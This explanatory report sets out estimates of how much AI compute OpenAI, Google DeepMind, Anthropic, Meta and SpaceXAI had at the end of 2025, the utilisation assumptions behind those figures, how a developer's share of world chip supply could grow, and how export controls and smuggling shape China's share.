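OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, while Google and Meta use many of theirs for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

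| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | a rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | share of Meta's chips |
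| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | data on its two main sites |

"Used" here means available to the developer, whether or not the chips are busy. The estimate for OpenAI is the most direct, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles Nvidia's overall sales, which gives about 890 H100e per megawatt. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, comes to 1.64 million H100e.

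The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the chain from ownership to use:

4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind = 1.58 million H100e

Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the rest, or 46 per cent overall. Both shares involve a lot of guesswork, and the overall share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Better chip counts would therefore do little to narrow the range of estimates for DeepMind's compute.

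The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 74 per cent of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025. Anthropic may have spent less because it added much of its capacity late in the year, and because the Trainium2s that probably made up about half of its fleet are cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was writing about a competitor.

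The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation if the delay was one quarter. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers running freely available models, and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements, among other uses. OpenAI's figure would be up to about 25 per cent higher if it included the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers.

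Dean assumed that the leading developer would have about 9 per cent of a stock of 18 million H100e in late 2025, or 1.6 million H100e. This was close to OpenAI's 1.74 million, which was 8.5 per cent of all the compute sold.

Compute can also move between companies without new chips being made. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone equalled nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had five months earlier. A forecast of chip volumes could not have predicted Anthropic's gain or SpaceXAI's matching loss.

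### Utilisation

Cloud companies also use "utilisation" to mean the share of hours in which their chips are rented or busy, rather than the share of rated speed that the chips reach while working. Chips that are busy 80 per cent of the time, and run at 40 per cent of their rated speed when busy, average 32 per cent of their rated speed overall.

Both numbers are conventional assumptions. Epoch AI uses 80 per cent to check its CoreWeave estimate against the company's revenue, and Pilz and colleagues use 40 per cent for training, as does Dean. Dean uses 30 per cent for a developer's whole yearly budget, but only 10 per cent for serving users, because their requests are hard to group efficiently. A developer that raised its average from 30 to 40 per cent would get a third more compute from the same chips, which is more than some of the disputed chip counts would add.

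### What a million H100e can train

A calculation for one large training run shows what these quantities mean. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer uses one million H100e for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

10^6 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^27 operations

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The million H100e could do seven times as many operations in 100 days, or repeat the Grok 4 run in about two weeks. Using 8-bit numbers would make the chips up to twice as fast.

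A training run the size of Grok 4's, spread over 100 days, needs about 145,000 H100e. OpenAI had 12 times that at the end of 2025. Dean had projected a run of 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times the size of Grok 4's, between July 2025 and February 2026. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so a run of that size may have taken place without outsiders knowing. Developers may also have chosen to use the chips for other things.

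A developer's total includes chips at many sites, but a single run works best on chips with fast connections between them. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which had about 700,000 H100 equivalents. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### How long a developer can outgrow supply

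A developer can grow faster than the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it:

growth in share = growth in developer's compute ÷ growth in supply

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. If a developer's total compute grew at that rate while supply grew 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022, its share of supply would grow 1.5-fold a year. The table starts from a share of 5 per cent and also gives results for slower supply growth.

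| Years from the start | Supply grows 3.3-fold | Supply grows 2.5-fold | Supply grows 2.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | 59% |

The developer would pass half of the world's compute during the third year if supply grew 2.2-fold a year, and after five and a half years if it grew 3.3-fold. Small differences in supply growth greatly change how long the leading developers can keep up their pace.

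Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. In 2025, OpenAI's share of all compute sold rose from 5.8 to 8.5 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. In You's illustration, the top two developers' compute grows 4-fold a year while the world's triples, so their share rises from 20 per cent to roughly 80 per cent within five years. But the world's stock of compute grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued and OpenAI and Anthropic's compute grew 4-fold a year, the two would hold half of the stock by about the middle of 2028.

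After that, the leading developers' compute could grow little faster than the supply. By You's calculation, sustaining 4-fold growth would require companies to more than double their spending on data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the developers' compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

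### More chips and faster chips

Pilz and colleagues separated the two sources of growth in the largest AI supercomputers. They collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

| Measure | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
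| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 1.8–2.1 |

In the fitted trend, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year, so they contributed about equally to the growth of about 2.5 times a year in total performance. Comparing only the first and last leading systems also suggests equal contributions, but slower growth. Summit, the leader in 2019, had about 27,600 V100 GPUs, and Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had seven times as many chips, each eight times as fast, so number and speed each grew about 1.4 times a year. The fitted trend is steeper because Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time.

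The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing systems could change the growth rates. Even so, a forecaster who counts only chips would miss about half of the growth in these machines' computing power.

The largest training runs grew faster than the machines, partly because they lasted longer. When Pilz and colleagues used each chip's fastest number format, the leading company systems grew 3-fold a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year:

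3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2 times a year

This matches an earlier estimate of growth in the largest runs. Developers can't extend runs indefinitely, because a model that takes years to train may be out of date when it is finished. The leading company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest runs needed, so machine size did not limit those runs.

### Training, experiments and users

A final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 research took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final runs. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e, enough for six 100-day runs the size of Grok 4's if OpenAI had run no experiments.

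Dean expected the leading developer to spend 40 per cent of its compute on training runs and 30 per cent on serving users in 2025. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute. He projected 20 per cent for training and 35 per cent for experiments in late 2027, assuming that AI systems would by then do much of the research and need compute to test their ideas.

Demand from users could push the split the other way. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A developer that meets more of this demand earns more money for future chips but has fewer chips for research now. Total supply could therefore double while the compute for training hardly grows.

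Better algorithms also let a given amount of compute do more. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Even the low end exceeds the growth rate of chip supply. But lower prices can attract more users or lead developers to run models for longer on each task, so total demand for chips may still rise.

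The small gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models is further evidence that capability depends on more than compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If capability depended only on compute, and training compute grew 5-fold a year, a tenfold gap would put a developer about 17 months behind. Yet the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026.

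The comparison is loose, because spending covers much more than training and other companies also make open models. Smaller developers may also train on the output of larger developers' models (distillation), in which case they would still depend on compute that the larger developers had already used.

### Where the mix of chips matters

Adding all chips into one H100e total assumes that one chip can replace another, which isn't true of chips built only for inference. Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole wafer, has 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, according to Dean. But it has only 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, little more than half as much memory as an H100. Its value in H100e therefore depends heavily on the task.

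Inference chips can help with training indirectly by freeing up GPUs. Suppose a developer has a million H100e of GPUs and uses half to serve users and half for research. If it adds inference chips that can do the work of 250,000 H100e, it can move the same amount of GPU compute to research, increasing research compute from 500,000 to 750,000 H100e. Once inference chips have replaced all the GPUs that serve users, adding more doesn't free up any more compute for training.

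Custom chips also limit who can use the compute. A developer that rents TPUs or Trainiums, as Anthropic does, has to adapt its software to them, and the chips' owner decides how many to offer.

Export controls distribute compute unevenly between countries as well as companies. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing speed in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Measured in H100e, the ratio was nearly eight to one (850,000 against 110,000), probably because more of China's systems used chips without a fast 8-bit mode.

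Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia through official channels since 2022. It estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025. The smuggled chips could raise China's stock of Nvidia compute to as much as 2 million H100e, but they don't change the world total, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to other buyers. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in data centres abroad, a practice that the export rules of November 2026 now restrict.
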